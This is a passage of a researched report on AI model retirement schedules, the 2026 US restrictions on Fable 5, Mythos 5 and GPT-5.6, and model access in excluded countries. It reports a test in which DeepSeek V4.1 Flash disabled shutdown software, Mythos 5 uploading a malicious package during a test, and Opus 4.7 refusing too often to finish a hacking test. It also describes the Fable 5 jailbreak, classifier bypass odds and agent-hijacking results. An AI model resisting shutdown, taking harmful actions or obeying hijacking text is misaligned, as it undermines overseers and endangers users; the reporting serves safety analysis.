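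The policy allows a faster timetable when safety or compliance requires it, but the notice doesn't cite that exception. The older May 2024 snapshot got the full six months earlier in the year, which also doesn't suggest an urgent safety problem with GPT-4o. Cost is a more likely motive. Anthropic says it retires models to free up capacity for new ones. In an April 2026 e-mail, copied into the developer-forum post *Deprecation notice*, OpenAI said an earlier round of shutdowns was meant to improve reliability and simplify the choice of models. OpenAI has not confirmed any of these motives for GPT-4o. The date was unchanged on 26 November, when Digital Matters checked it for *AI Model Deadlines, December 15 to January 22* (2026).

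OpenAI has not published how many API requests still go to GPT-4o, which makes the shutdown harder to judge. For the API, it has referred only to "declining usage" of some older models, and Anthropic's retirement page has no usage figures either. OpenAI gave a figure of 0.1% for ChatGPT, but this can't be applied to the API, because people had to select GPT-4o deliberately in the app, whereas software keeps calling the model its developer specified.

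### Who decides when a version goes

Companies that sell models have quite different rules for retiring them. The table includes Databricks, a data-software company that resells models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others.

| Company | Stages | Minimum notice |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Active, deprecated, shutdown | Six months for generally available models, three for specialised variants and image models, sometimes two weeks for previews |
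| Anthropic | Active, legacy, deprecated, retired | 60 days for publicly released models |
| Databricks | Legacy, deprecated, retired | 30 or 90 days |

Anthropic now gives users close to its minimum notice before retiring a model. It gave users of Claude 3 Opus more than six months' notice in 2025, but 60 to 62 days for every retirement date it announced in 2026.

Models also stay in service for less time than they used to. The table counts from the date in each snapshot's name.

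| Snapshot | End of service in the maker's API | Age at the end |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | October 2026 | 40 months |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | January 2027 | 29 months |
| GPT-4.1 (April 2025) | January 2027 | 21 months |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | December 2026 | 16 months |
| Claude 3 Opus (February 2024) | January 2026 | 22 months |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | June 2026 | 13 months |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | January 2027 | 15 months |

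GPT-4o's long service may therefore have come at the end of a period when models were retired more slowly. If recent practice continues, a developer who pins a new version today can expect to keep it for a year or a year and a half. That limits how old a model anyone can still be using on its maker's own service, but it also forces developers to upgrade more often.

Cloud providers that resell a model may retire it earlier or later than its maker does. According to an answer on Microsoft Learn, Microsoft's documentation and help site, Azure's standard service dropped the August 2024 version of GPT-4o on 31 March 2026, and its other types of service, including reserved capacity, were to follow on 1 October. Azure customers therefore lose this version three to nine months before OpenAI's own customers do. Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 4 on 15 June 2026, but Databricks' *AI models maintenance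 policy* gives a retirement date of 9 October, almost four months later. A company that wants to be sure an old version is gone from its systems has to check every supplier.

Companies also differ in what they do on the final day. At both OpenAI and Anthropic, requests to a retired model fail, so the owner of the software finds out at once. When a maker gives less notice than Databricks promises its customers, Databricks may send their requests to a similar version for the remaining time, provided that the price is the same and the software still works. From March to June 2026, it sent requests for Google's Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro. A replacement may behave differently even if the software still works, though the tests of rule-breaking agents described earlier suggest that this one was an improvement.

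Some customers can keep using an old version after other users have moved to a newer one. Organisations with Enterprise or Edu plans can switch on certain older models in ChatGPT for a limited period, according to OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*. OpenAI may also sell dedicated capacity to developers. A large bank may therefore still be running GPT-4o in 2028, if it is willing to pay. Whether it would then get new classifiers would depend on its contract.

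### Breaking what works

The practical argument for retiring models slowly is that changing the model can break software that someone has already tested. OpenAI recommends GPT-6 Luna as the replacement for the last GPT-4o snapshots. Digital Matters explains that Luna costs less per unit of text but reasons before it answers unless told otherwise, which can make answers slower and more expensive. It can also break function calling in plugins written for the older models. Function calling lets a model trigger actions in other software, so a booking assistant may stop making bookings after the switch.

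Some failures are harder to notice, such as the security weaknesses of GPT-5.6 Luna described earlier. GPT-6 Luna is newer and may not share them, but a developer who moves to it without testing can't be sure. OpenAI had recommended a flagship model, GPT-5.6 Sol, as the replacement for the May 2024 snapshot.

Customers who trained their own copies of GPT-4o have the most work to do. Those copies stop working on the same day as the original, and OpenAI is closing its self-serve training to new jobs on 15 December 2026, three weeks earlier than it had announced. Digital Matters concludes that these customers have no OpenAI model left on which to repeat the training. If a clinic had trained its copy to pass certain questions to a nurse, it would have to reproduce that behaviour with written instructions and test it again, during a notice period that includes Christmas.

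Anthropic acknowledges that retiring its models has drawbacks. People who value a particular model must switch to another, and researchers can no longer compare it with later ones. Losing that comparison affects everyone's safety to some extent, because researchers found most of the regressions described earlier by running the same attacks on the old and new versions. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of its old models and hopes to make them available again, which would allow such comparisons without leaving old versions in everyday use.

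The argument for retiring models quickly is strongest when the people at risk didn't choose the version. Digital Matters warns that a chatbot or content helper from 2024 may still be using GPT-4o because nobody has opened its settings since. A longer notice period does little for such a site. If its owner ignores the e-mails, visitors use the old model for six months instead of three, and the software still breaks when the model is retired.

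Keeping an old version on sale also costs money and takes staff time, because it occupies hardware and somebody has to check that each new safeguard works with it. As long as it is on sale, attackers can use it.

Databricks partly addresses this problem by restricting access to older models. Once it marks a model as legacy, only customers who used it in the previous 30 days keep access. This lets businesses keep running systems they have already tested while preventing newcomers from seeking out a weak old model there. OpenAI applied a similar rule when it wound down self-serve training, closing it first to organisations that had never used it. Its deprecation policy for models has no such rule, and a deprecated GPT-4o remains usable until the shutdown date.

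How long a version should stay available also depends on who would be harmed by keeping it. A firm that has tested a pinned snapshot for sorting invoices benefits from six months' notice before it is retired, and keeping it poses little risk to others. A company that runs a chat app where people discuss suicide has much less reason to wait once it has a better model ready. It can switch models only for the sensitive messages, which gives people time to adjust.

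OpenAI tried to retire GPT-4o quickly in August 2025, but removing it without notice caused such an outcry that the company restored it within days, and subscribers went on using it for another six months. OpenAI might have retired the model sooner if it had given users a few weeks' warning and had a friendlier GPT-5 ready by the end of that time.

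## The American restrictions on Fable 5, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 in 2026

In June 2026 Anthropic's customers, including Americans, lost access to the company's two newest models in a single evening, after the US Commerce Department barred foreigners from using them. Developers who still use GPT-4o, by contrast, have had three months to prepare for its shutdown. GovAI had traced most late releases in Europe to regulation, mainly European privacy law, but this restriction came from the American government, which cited security.

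### Three days on sale

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. It put Fable 5 on general sale with strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, went only to a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, a programme in which selected organisations use AI to find and fix security holes in important software. Anthropic started the programme in April with an earlier model, Mythos Preview.

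On the Friday of that week, at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone but kept its other models available.

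Access came back in stages:

| Dates in 2026 | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 to 12 June | Any customer | A small group of Glasswing partners |
| 12 to 26 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 to 30 June | No customers | Over 100 US companies and federal agencies |
| From 1 July | Any customer | Approved US organisations, with foreign partners to follow |

The order did not cause a release delay for Fable 5, as GovAI defines the term, because Europeans and Americans gained and lost access on the same days. A count based on release dates would therefore not include the almost 19 days users spent without the model. For Mythos 5, the order created a gap between countries because American organisations regained access first.

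Few people had probably come to depend on Fable 5 in three days, and most could return to Opus 4.8, which they had used the week before. Businesses that had already built Fable 5 into their software had a harder time. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's client note, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, singled out companies whose software adopts the latest model automatically. Businesses that had pinned their software to Opus 4.8 had no interruption.

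### The government's reasons

The government did not publish Lutnick's letter, but Reuters saw a copy. Lutnick wrote that officials feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), an administration official said the more immediate cause was that another company had claimed it could jailbreak Mythos and Anthropic had not agreed to pause the release. The official said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems, perhaps within a few weeks.

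The other company was Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Its report concerned Fable 5, and accounts of what it found differ widely. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* says that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave access to the full cyber abilities of Mythos 5. According to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, described the result as the "operability of a cyber weapon" and said that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company had never refused a fix, and that officials first called to demand that it take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes and gave no details.

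In July a House committee questioned Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls. S&P Global (2026) reports that he said the decision was based on the government's "evaluation of the risks" and not on a phone call. When members asked who had done the evaluation, Kessler pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the department's AI testing body. But according to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested Fable 5's safeguards before and after the repair and agreed that both versions were extraordinarily strong. CAISI may have had other concerns, and Anthropic is reporting its opinion secondhand, but that opinion is hard to reconcile with the claim that the original safeguards had failed completely.

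Politics may have played a part. The Pentagon had already blacklisted Anthropic for refusing some military uses of its models, and Rozenshtein notes reports that the government had no plans to control other companies' models with similar cyber skills. But two weeks later officials asked OpenAI to restrict a new model, so Anthropic was not their only concern.

The legal basis was also new. Export law has not usually covered people abroad who use American software over the internet. Rozenshtein thinks a control on the weights would have been easiest to defend. That control would have applied to Anthropic's foreign employees, possibly including researchers the company needed to fix the flaw, but not to ordinary users, because the weights never leave Anthropic's servers.

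### What the jailbreak gave an attacker

Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities, a task its safeguards should have blocked. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Anthropic said the technique was essentially to ask the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws.

Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could all find the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tested could produce the exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from October 2025. A Chinese intelligence service could therefore have used a Chinese model for these tasks throughout the suspension.

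Whether the order made anyone safer depends on what else the technique could do. Moving everyone to older models made jailbreaks more likely to work. Anthropic had described Fable's safeguards as "substantially more effective" than those of any model it or others had deployed before, and in Franco's tests attacks succeeded about twice as often against Opus 4.8 as against Fable 5. A successful jailbreak became less useful to an attacker only if the attack needed skills the older models lack.

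If Amazon's technique unlocked those skills, withdrawing Fable 5 for a few weeks was reasonable, even though people fell back on a model with weaker safeguards. If it unlocked only what Haiku 4.5 can also do, the withdrawal left users with weaker safeguards without reducing what attackers could do.

Fable 5, like the later Opus 5, passes risky requests to the older Opus 4.8, which shows that Anthropic accepts the government's general reasoning. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Opus 4.8 isn't capable enough to complete those requests.

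The public evidence suggests that the jailbreak was minor. Before the launch, outsiders made about 100,000 attempts to break Fable's safeguards for a bounty. SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public*, citing the system card, reports that they found no universal jailbreak and only two that worked on specific, simpler tasks. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter asking the government to lift the restrictions.

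Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic, though, and the company's comparison with other models covers only the tasks in Amazon's report. A jailbreak that exposes a flaw that is easy to find in one program might expose much harder ones in another. Anthropic says the technique revealed no abilities unique to Mythos, and the government has not published evidence to the contrary.

### A new classifier around the same model

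Anthropic repaired Fable 5 by training a better classifier rather than a new model. Its classifiers are meant to block plainly harmful requests, such as building a chain of exploits, and ambiguous ones, such as searching for vulnerabilities, which both attackers and defenders do. Anthropic also sets them to block some requests that are probably harmless. It calls this a safety margin and made it wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

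When the classifier has a wide margin, someone can get past it without getting anything dangerous. Anthropic puts Amazon's technique in this category because it produced only routine defensive work. A narrow harmful jailbreak does unlock one dangerous behaviour, but far less than a universal jailbreak would.

The new classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. When it blocks a request, users see a notice and Opus 4.8 answers instead. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, though Anthropic gave no figure for the increase. Fable 5 users therefore had more of their routine coding requests answered by an older model, at least until Anthropic loosened the safeguards with Fable 5.1 in September.

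The 99% figure applies to one technique, and attackers will change their wording. They can also repeat the same attempt. If 1% of attempts got through and each attempt were independent, someone who tried 100 times would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic says the few answers that get through may not contain enough detail to help an attacker.

Anthropic could have made the repair without first switching the model off. The suspension prevented people from using the technique while Anthropic trained the classifier, but how much this reduced harm depends on how dangerous the technique was. When Fable 5 returned, users of Anthropic's own services in every country got the new classifier on the same day, without installing anything. Customers of Amazon, Google and Microsoft's cloud services had to wait for those companies to restore the model.

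After the dispute Anthropic began drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It proposed four criteria:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how little work it takes to turn into an attack
- how easily other people can find it

If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's technique would probably have scored low on the first criterion, but it might have scored high on the third, since it took little more than a request to fix code. The government and Anthropic disagreed mainly about the first two criteria, and an agreed test for those might have settled the dispute before Lutnick sent the letter.

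Safeguards around a model can also give customers a reason to keep using an older one. Anthropic required customers to let it keep their Fable 5 data for 30 days so that it could investigate jailbreaks, and acknowledged that this lost it goodwill. A law firm or hospital that must not leave records with a supplier might have preferred an older model for that reason alone. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic introduced a system that keeps the data in cloud storage the customer controls.

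### GPT-5.6's limited preview

On 26 June, while Fable 5 was still off, OpenAI released the three GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners. It had planned a staggered release, but Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* reports that the company had not expected the government to approve each customer or limit the number to about 20 companies. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says only that OpenAI had told officials which partners were taking part.

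*ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026) reports that the White House cleared a wider release after technical testing, and that OpenAI scheduled it for 9 July. Most people therefore waited 13 days. Unlike Anthropic's customers, they did not lose a model they already had, and they could keep using GPT-5.5. It had resisted prompt injection about as well as Sol, so a company worried about that risk lost little by waiting.

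The wait could have mattered more to defenders. OpenAI described Sol as its best model yet for cybersecurity and better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities than at carrying out complete attacks. It objected that government-controlled access keeps the best tools from defenders and foreign partners and should not become the norm. But the preview also served safety, because outside experts continued to attack the safeguards while it ran. OpenAI had already used computing equivalent to more than 700,000 hours on one A100 AI chip to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. If the experts found a serious weakness, OpenAI could repair it while only about 20 companies, rather than the whole public, were exposed.

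An executive order of 2 June sets out a more regular process, in which developers can voluntarily give the government access to a model up to 30 days before release and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" for early access. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know his bureau has tools to limit a model's distribution if they do not use this process. If testing happens before anyone can buy the model, all countries wait equally and no release delay appears in the statistics. Defenders who are not trusted partners would still start later than those who are.

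### ENISA's wait for Mythos 5

ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was not in that group for most of the summer. The European Commission confirmed on 10 September that the agency was testing Mythos 5. This was three months after Anthropic released the model to selected partners and about 11 weeks after approved American organisations regained access.

The American order explains only part of ENISA's wait. Anthropic offered access after meeting the Commission in San Francisco on 29 May, but the EU first had to set up its own security safeguards, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* reports that the two sides then spent months negotiating the kind of access ENISA would get. The formal export controls covered 18 days of this period. After they ended, Anthropic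 still coordinated with the US government before letting foreign partners back in, so American policy probably delayed ENISA by more than 18 days.

ENISA got OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release on 3 September, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. Comparing this with Mythos 5 is somewhat unfair to Anthropic, which never put that model on general sale and was offering a version with fewer safeguards. There was also good reason to settle the security arrangements first. The day before the Commission's confirmation, Anthropic disclosed that Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software, during a misconfigured test.

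Even then, ENISA did not have access to the newest version, Mythos 5.1, a Commission spokesperson told Techzine. An insider said the UK AI Security Institute, one of the first bodies outside the United States to test the original Mythos, also lacked access. Anthropic then released Mythos 5.2 in November. The Commission does not appear to have announced an upgrade, and if ENISA is still on Mythos 5, it is now two versions behind.

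### Whether European defenders lost anything

ENISA advises governments and companies but does not maintain the software that European hospitals or power stations use. Its late access would have made Europeans less safe only if it had delayed or prevented fixes for software vulnerabilities.

European users can often benefit from security work done with Mythos Preview without having access to the model, because when a software maker repairs a flaw, users everywhere can install the same update. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mythos Preview also found a flaw in wolfSSL, a security library used on billions of devices, that would have let attackers create convincing fake websites for banks. The library's maintainers have fixed it. On 2 June Anthropic added about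 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them suppliers of software that others rely on (Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026)).

Finding flaws was also no longer the hardest part. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 530 serious vulnerabilities to the maintainers of open-source software, who had patched 75 of them, or 14%. Another 827 had been confirmed but not yet reported. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down. Anthropic said that many reports were recent and that its count of patches was probably too low, but acknowledged that its reports were adding to an overloaded system. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, called Anthropic's refusal to release details "a big problem".

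In a hypothetical example, a European water company's control software has 40 serious flaws. A publicly available model finds 25 of them and Mythos 5 finds 35. If the engineers can fix five a month, they will fix 15 in three months with either model. Mythos 5 helps during those months only if it speeds up the repairs or directs the engineers to more dangerous flaws. Both are possible, and many Glasswing partners use Mythos Preview to write patches, which could speed up repairs.

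European defenders also had other models. In three weeks, customers of Claude Security, an Anthropic product that scans code, used Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities, mostly in their own code, which they could change without waiting for volunteer maintainers. OpenAI said GPT-5.6 Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview on a test of writing exploits. ENISA had access to a specialised version, GPT-5.6-Cyber, before it got Mythos 5 (Newman, 2026, in *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model*). In July the European Commission's *Commission presents EU Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) advised organisations to start with the AI they could already get, including open-source models.

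These substitutes leave some gaps. Fable 5's classifiers block much of the security work that Mythos 5 allows, so a European defender who asked Fable 5 to look for vulnerabilities often got an answer from Opus 4.8 instead. Anthropic says generally available models cannot find the most sophisticated flaws, although Schneier disputes that Mythos finds flaws better than other models. The British institute's tests partly support Anthropic, since Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multistep cyberattacks.

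Fixes made by American partners also do not protect software that only Europeans use, such as a national health-record system or a utility's own control program. Organizations without the model, such as a bank in Madrid, miss other benefits of access too. One Glasswing bank used Mythos Preview to help stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after an attacker broke into a customer's e-mail account and made fake phone calls.

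On 2 June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards against misuse. By that estimate, a three-month wait used up between a quarter and half of the time available to prepare. The administration official who wanted the models locked down until American systems were stronger also reasoned that defenders needed time, but this approach gave time and tools to American defenders first. Five days before Fable 5 returned to the public, approved American organisations regained access to Mythos 5. ENISA got access to Mythos 5 ten weeks after Fable 5's return.

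Nobody has shown that an attack in Europe succeeded because ENISA or a European company lacked Mythos 5. Any harm most likely came from sophisticated flaws that went unfound in software that only Europeans run. ENISA could measure part of this by scanning the same European programs with Mythos 5 and with the best models it had in July, counting the serious flaws that only Mythos 5 found, and checking whether attackers had used any of them in the meantime. ENISA and the Commission's research centre are building a secure platform for testing AI in cybersecurity, due by the end of 2026.

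## Countries where the leading models are not sold

ENISA eventually got Mythos 5, but people in some countries have no release date to wait for because American companies do not sell their leading models there. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) names China, Russia and Iran as places where developers cannot use OpenAI's API directly. Together, these countries have about a fifth of the world's population.

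A developer in Tehran can't buy either GPT-6 Astra or GPT-5.5 from OpenAI, so the earlier formula for extra harm, which compares an old version of a model with a newer one, doesn't apply. The developer can instead use a reseller that claims to provide an American model, or a model from a company that serves Iran. Whether people there are less safe depends on how those substitutes behave.

### Who leaves countries out

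OpenAI has one list of countries where it supports its API and another, *ChatGPT Supported Countries*, for its app. Afghanistan, Angola and Bangladesh are on both lists and Belarus is on neither, so poverty alone doesn't keep a country off. OpenAI may suspend accounts that use its services from unlisted countries. It also blocks customers whose payment method is from an unlisted country, according to its *ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories*.

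Google lists the countries where its Gemini API and its developer tool, AI Studio, are available, but suggests that developers elsewhere try the Gemini API on its cloud platform. Businesses in unlisted countries may therefore still be able to buy Gemini.

Anthropic's terms of service prohibit use in certain regions, including China, because of "legal, regulatory, and security risks" (Anthropic, *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions*, 2025). The company argues that laws in such countries can force firms to share data or cooperate with intelligence services.

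Unlike the June order on Fable 5, these lists come from the companies themselves, but governments still limit the companies' choices. American sanctions restrict business with Iran, and China requires AI services to follow its laws and administrative rules, so Anthropic could not open in Shanghai just by changing its terms.

### What resellers provide

Zhang and colleagues studied what they call shadow APIs, services that sell indirect access to a company's models, ignore its regional limits and do not document where their answers come from. They found 17 by searching the code that scientists publish with their papers. Of 92 projects that called a language model through an API, all from two 2024 conferences, 21 used at least one shadow API. Individuals who did not clearly identify themselves ran 15 of the 17 services, and four services have since closed.

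The researchers then tested three popular services, labelled A, E and H, each of which claimed to offer the same eight models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, a Chinese company. To check which model was answering, they used a fingerprinting program that sends chosen questions and compares the answers with those of known models. In 11 of the 24 cases, the closest match was a different model from the one advertised. In three more, the model matched, but its answers were unusually far from those of the official version.

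Fingerprinting makes mistakes, so the researchers also tested it on services they had set up themselves. It was right 96% of the time and wrongly flagged an honest service 3% of the time. At that rate, 24 honest cases would produce about one false alarm. In a second test, the researchers checked whether a reseller's answers could plausibly have come from the same source as the official model's.

| Service | Models that failed fingerprinting (of 8) | Second test: answers differed from the official model's (of 22 comparisons) |
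|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 19 |
| E | 2 | 7 |
| H | 4 | 14 |

Customers of service E were therefore much more likely to get what they paid for, but they couldn't easily know that. A service can also change the model behind a name at any time, so one that passes the tests once may not pass them later. The results cover only these three services, and the search of research code doesn't show how many ordinary people use resellers.

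Some of the apparent substitutes were much weaker models. When two of the services were asked for GPT-5, their answers most resembled those of GLM-4-9B, a small Chinese open-weight model, although neither match was close. But in four of the 11 mismatches, the substitute appeared to be a larger or newer model from the same company. Two services that advertised Gemini 2.0 Flash, for example, seem to have been running Gemini 2.5 Flash. In only one mismatch did the substitute appear to be an older version of the advertised model.

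### Jailbreaks and wrong answers

Zhang and colleagues also tried four known jailbreaks on three of the models, using 150 harmful requests, and had another model score how harmful the answers were. Answers from the resold models were sometimes less harmful than the official ones and sometimes more. Under one attack, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.67 to 0.68 through the resellers, compared with 0.90 through Google's own API. GPT-5 mini scored higher through one reseller than through the official API, but both scores were low, at 0.04 and 0.02. On a second set of requests, they were 0.05 and 0.01.

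These figures don't show that resold models are generally easier to misuse. The low Gemini scores may reflect poor answers rather than better safeguards, as low scores did for some weak models in Huang and colleagues' tests. The resold versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash got about 37% of medical exam questions right, compared with 83.82% for the official version.

One of those questions concerned a patient in labour with heavy bleeding who asks to move to another hospital. The official model answered correctly on all three tries, while all three resellers gave the same wrong answer every time. Fingerprinting had confirmed that all three resellers were serving Gemini 2.5 Flash, so even the right model can perform badly through a reseller. Zhang and colleagues could not establish why. For someone who asks a resold model about an illness, a wrong answer seems more dangerous than a jailbreak.

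Resellers also weaken the safeguards around a model. If hundreds of people share a reseller's account, the model's maker can't easily tell which of them is planning a fraud. In a joint advisory, the American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) report that Chinese AI companies use a grey market of this kind to get around regional limits, evade safeguards and make their activity harder to trace. The agencies are mainly worried about the copying of American models, but anyone else who buys through the same market is just as hard to trace.

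### DeepSeek and American models

People who don't want to rely on a reseller can use an open-weight model. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai publish the weights of some of their best models, so a business can run them in a country that OpenAI and Anthropic don't serve.

In September 2025 the Commerce Department's CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that R1-0528, the most secure of the three, complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when CAISI used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on R1-0528 were also 12 times as likely, on average, to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from the user's task, a form of prompt injection that CAISI calls agent hijacking. In CAISI's simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing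 e-mails, ran malware and stole login details.

A single upgrade can also make a roughly twelvefold difference. In Anthropic's coding tests without added safeguards, attacks succeeded about 12.5 times as often against Opus 4.8 as against Opus 5. The two studies used different attacks, so only the rough size of the ratios is comparable.

CAISI's May 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro covers only capability and cost. The newer security evidence comes from CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which compared GLM-5.2 with models including DeepSeek V4 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6. None of the 31 publicly available hijacking attacks that CAISI tried on GLM-5.2 succeeded. When software developed new attacks for each model, GLM-5.2 took longer to hijack than the other open-weight models, but not as long as the American ones. A business that needs an agent to read strangers' e-mails therefore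 has some reason to prefer GLM-5.2 to DeepSeek V4.

GLM-5.2's safeguards against misuse were uneven. It refused most plainly malicious requests about cyberattacks, even when they came with a jailbreak, but it never refused to help with any of ten tasks that involved building an exploit. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models but much more often than the American ones.

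The setup favoured the American models, because CAISI tested them with their makers' classifiers switched on but ran the Chinese models on its own servers without any. The comparison is fair for a company that downloads GLM-5.2 and adds no safeguards. It may not apply to people who use Z.ai's or DeepSeek's own service, which CAISI did not test and which may have extra safeguards.

### The evaluator's national interest

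CAISI is part of a government that wants American AI to win. It carried out the 2025 evaluation under President Trump's AI Action Plan. When Commerce Secretary Lutnick announced the results, he said that "American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted".

CAISI has nevertheless published results that favour Chinese models. In May 2026 it found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than the closest American equivalent on five of seven tests, though in 2025 it had found that an American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best for similar performance. The GLM-5.2 hijacking result also favoured a Chinese company.

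SaferAI, a non-profit, also found weak safeguards in GLM-5.2. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the model refused none of SaferAI's tasks in offensive hacking or in biology with both peaceful and harmful uses. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test. Those refusals protect potential victims, but they also hinder security teams that need to build an exploit to check their own defences. Such a team might choose GLM-5.2 even if Claude were sold in its country.

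Fangcun, a Beijing group that took no money or computing resources from DeepSeek, tested a more recent DeepSeek model, V4.1 Flash, through the company's public API in October 2026. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reports that the model did better than earlier V4 models in several tests, including those on blackmail and dangerous tools. However, when warned of an imminent shutdown, it disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests. The rate fell to 2% when the instructions explicitly told it to allow the shutdown. Fangcun cautions that the model often seemed to recognise that it was being tested.

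DeepSeek's models have improved since V4, so people who rely on them can fall behind too. API users may get the new version quickly, but a company that downloaded V4 has to replace its own copy, the same problem that users of downloaded Llama models face.

### Cheap models where everything is on sale

Many companies use Chinese models even though they could buy American ones. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party spent seven months investigating why. In a joint report, their Republican chairs conclude that American businesses choose Chinese models because the models are cheap, easy to customise and competitive with leading American systems. The chairs want to reduce the country's dependence on China, but they say American companies offer no open-weight model that matches the Chinese ones on price and performance.

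Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Chinese models help Airbnb handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. DoorDash, a food delivery company, has deployed 25 Chinese model families. Neither company has paid a Chinese developer, so sales figures are a poor measure of how widely businesses use these models.

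An Airbnb guest in California may therefore get help from a Chinese model even though every American model is on sale there. This does not necessarily make the guest less safe. The committees say that running Qwen on American servers greatly reduces the risk of sending data to China. A company of Airbnb's size can also afford to test the model and add its own classifiers. A small firm that downloads the same model to save money may not test it or add classifiers.

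Switching models later can be slow. DoorDash estimated that it would need six months to replace one Chinese model built into a larger system. Businesses in Russia or Iran would have fewer models to switch to, and their access to Chinese ones may not be secure. The committees cite reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models.

Open-weight models are also available to attackers everywhere. The committees say an American developer reported in September 2026 that Z.ai's newest open-weight model could build complete exploits about as well as Mythos Preview. Anyone can remove its safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. The committees also cite public reports that an attacker who broke into several large South Korean banks used a hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. The banks' customers were exposed regardless of which AI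 models they used.

### What to compare

A good Chinese model is about as capable as an American one from some months earlier. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about level with GPT-5, which was then eight months old, and GLM-5.2 level with GPT-5.2, which was six months older than GLM-5.2. Similar capability does not show that people who use the Chinese models are as safe as people who stayed on the comparable GPT models.

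The safety results don't support that conclusion. DeepSeek's R1-0528 and Claude Opus 4, one of the American models in CAISI's 2025 comparison, both date from May 2025, so age can't explain why R1-0528 was much easier to jailbreak than the American models as a group. A downloaded Chinese model also lacks the classifiers and monitoring that OpenAI can keep updating for an old GPT model. For people in an excluded country, the useful comparison is usually between the model they use and the one they would choose if it were sold there.

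The difference also lasts longer than a release delay. Suppose again that 200,000 people use an e-mail assistant and each faces an attack once every 10,000 days. If attacks succeed 1% of the time on the unavailable American model and 12% of the time on the substitute, using the substitute leads to 198 more successful attacks in 90 days and about 800 more in a year. The rates are invented, apart from the twelvefold ratio. People who only chat with a model face much less of this risk than those who give it access to their mailbox.

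Researchers could get better numbers by running the same attacks on DeepSeek's own service and on ChatGPT, each with its usual safeguards. CAISI compared Chinese and American models but ran the Chinese ones itself. Fangcun used DeepSeek's service but has not reported a comparison with American models. Customers of resellers are harder to study because the model sold under a given name may have changed by the time the results are published.

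## Late security patches for ordinary software

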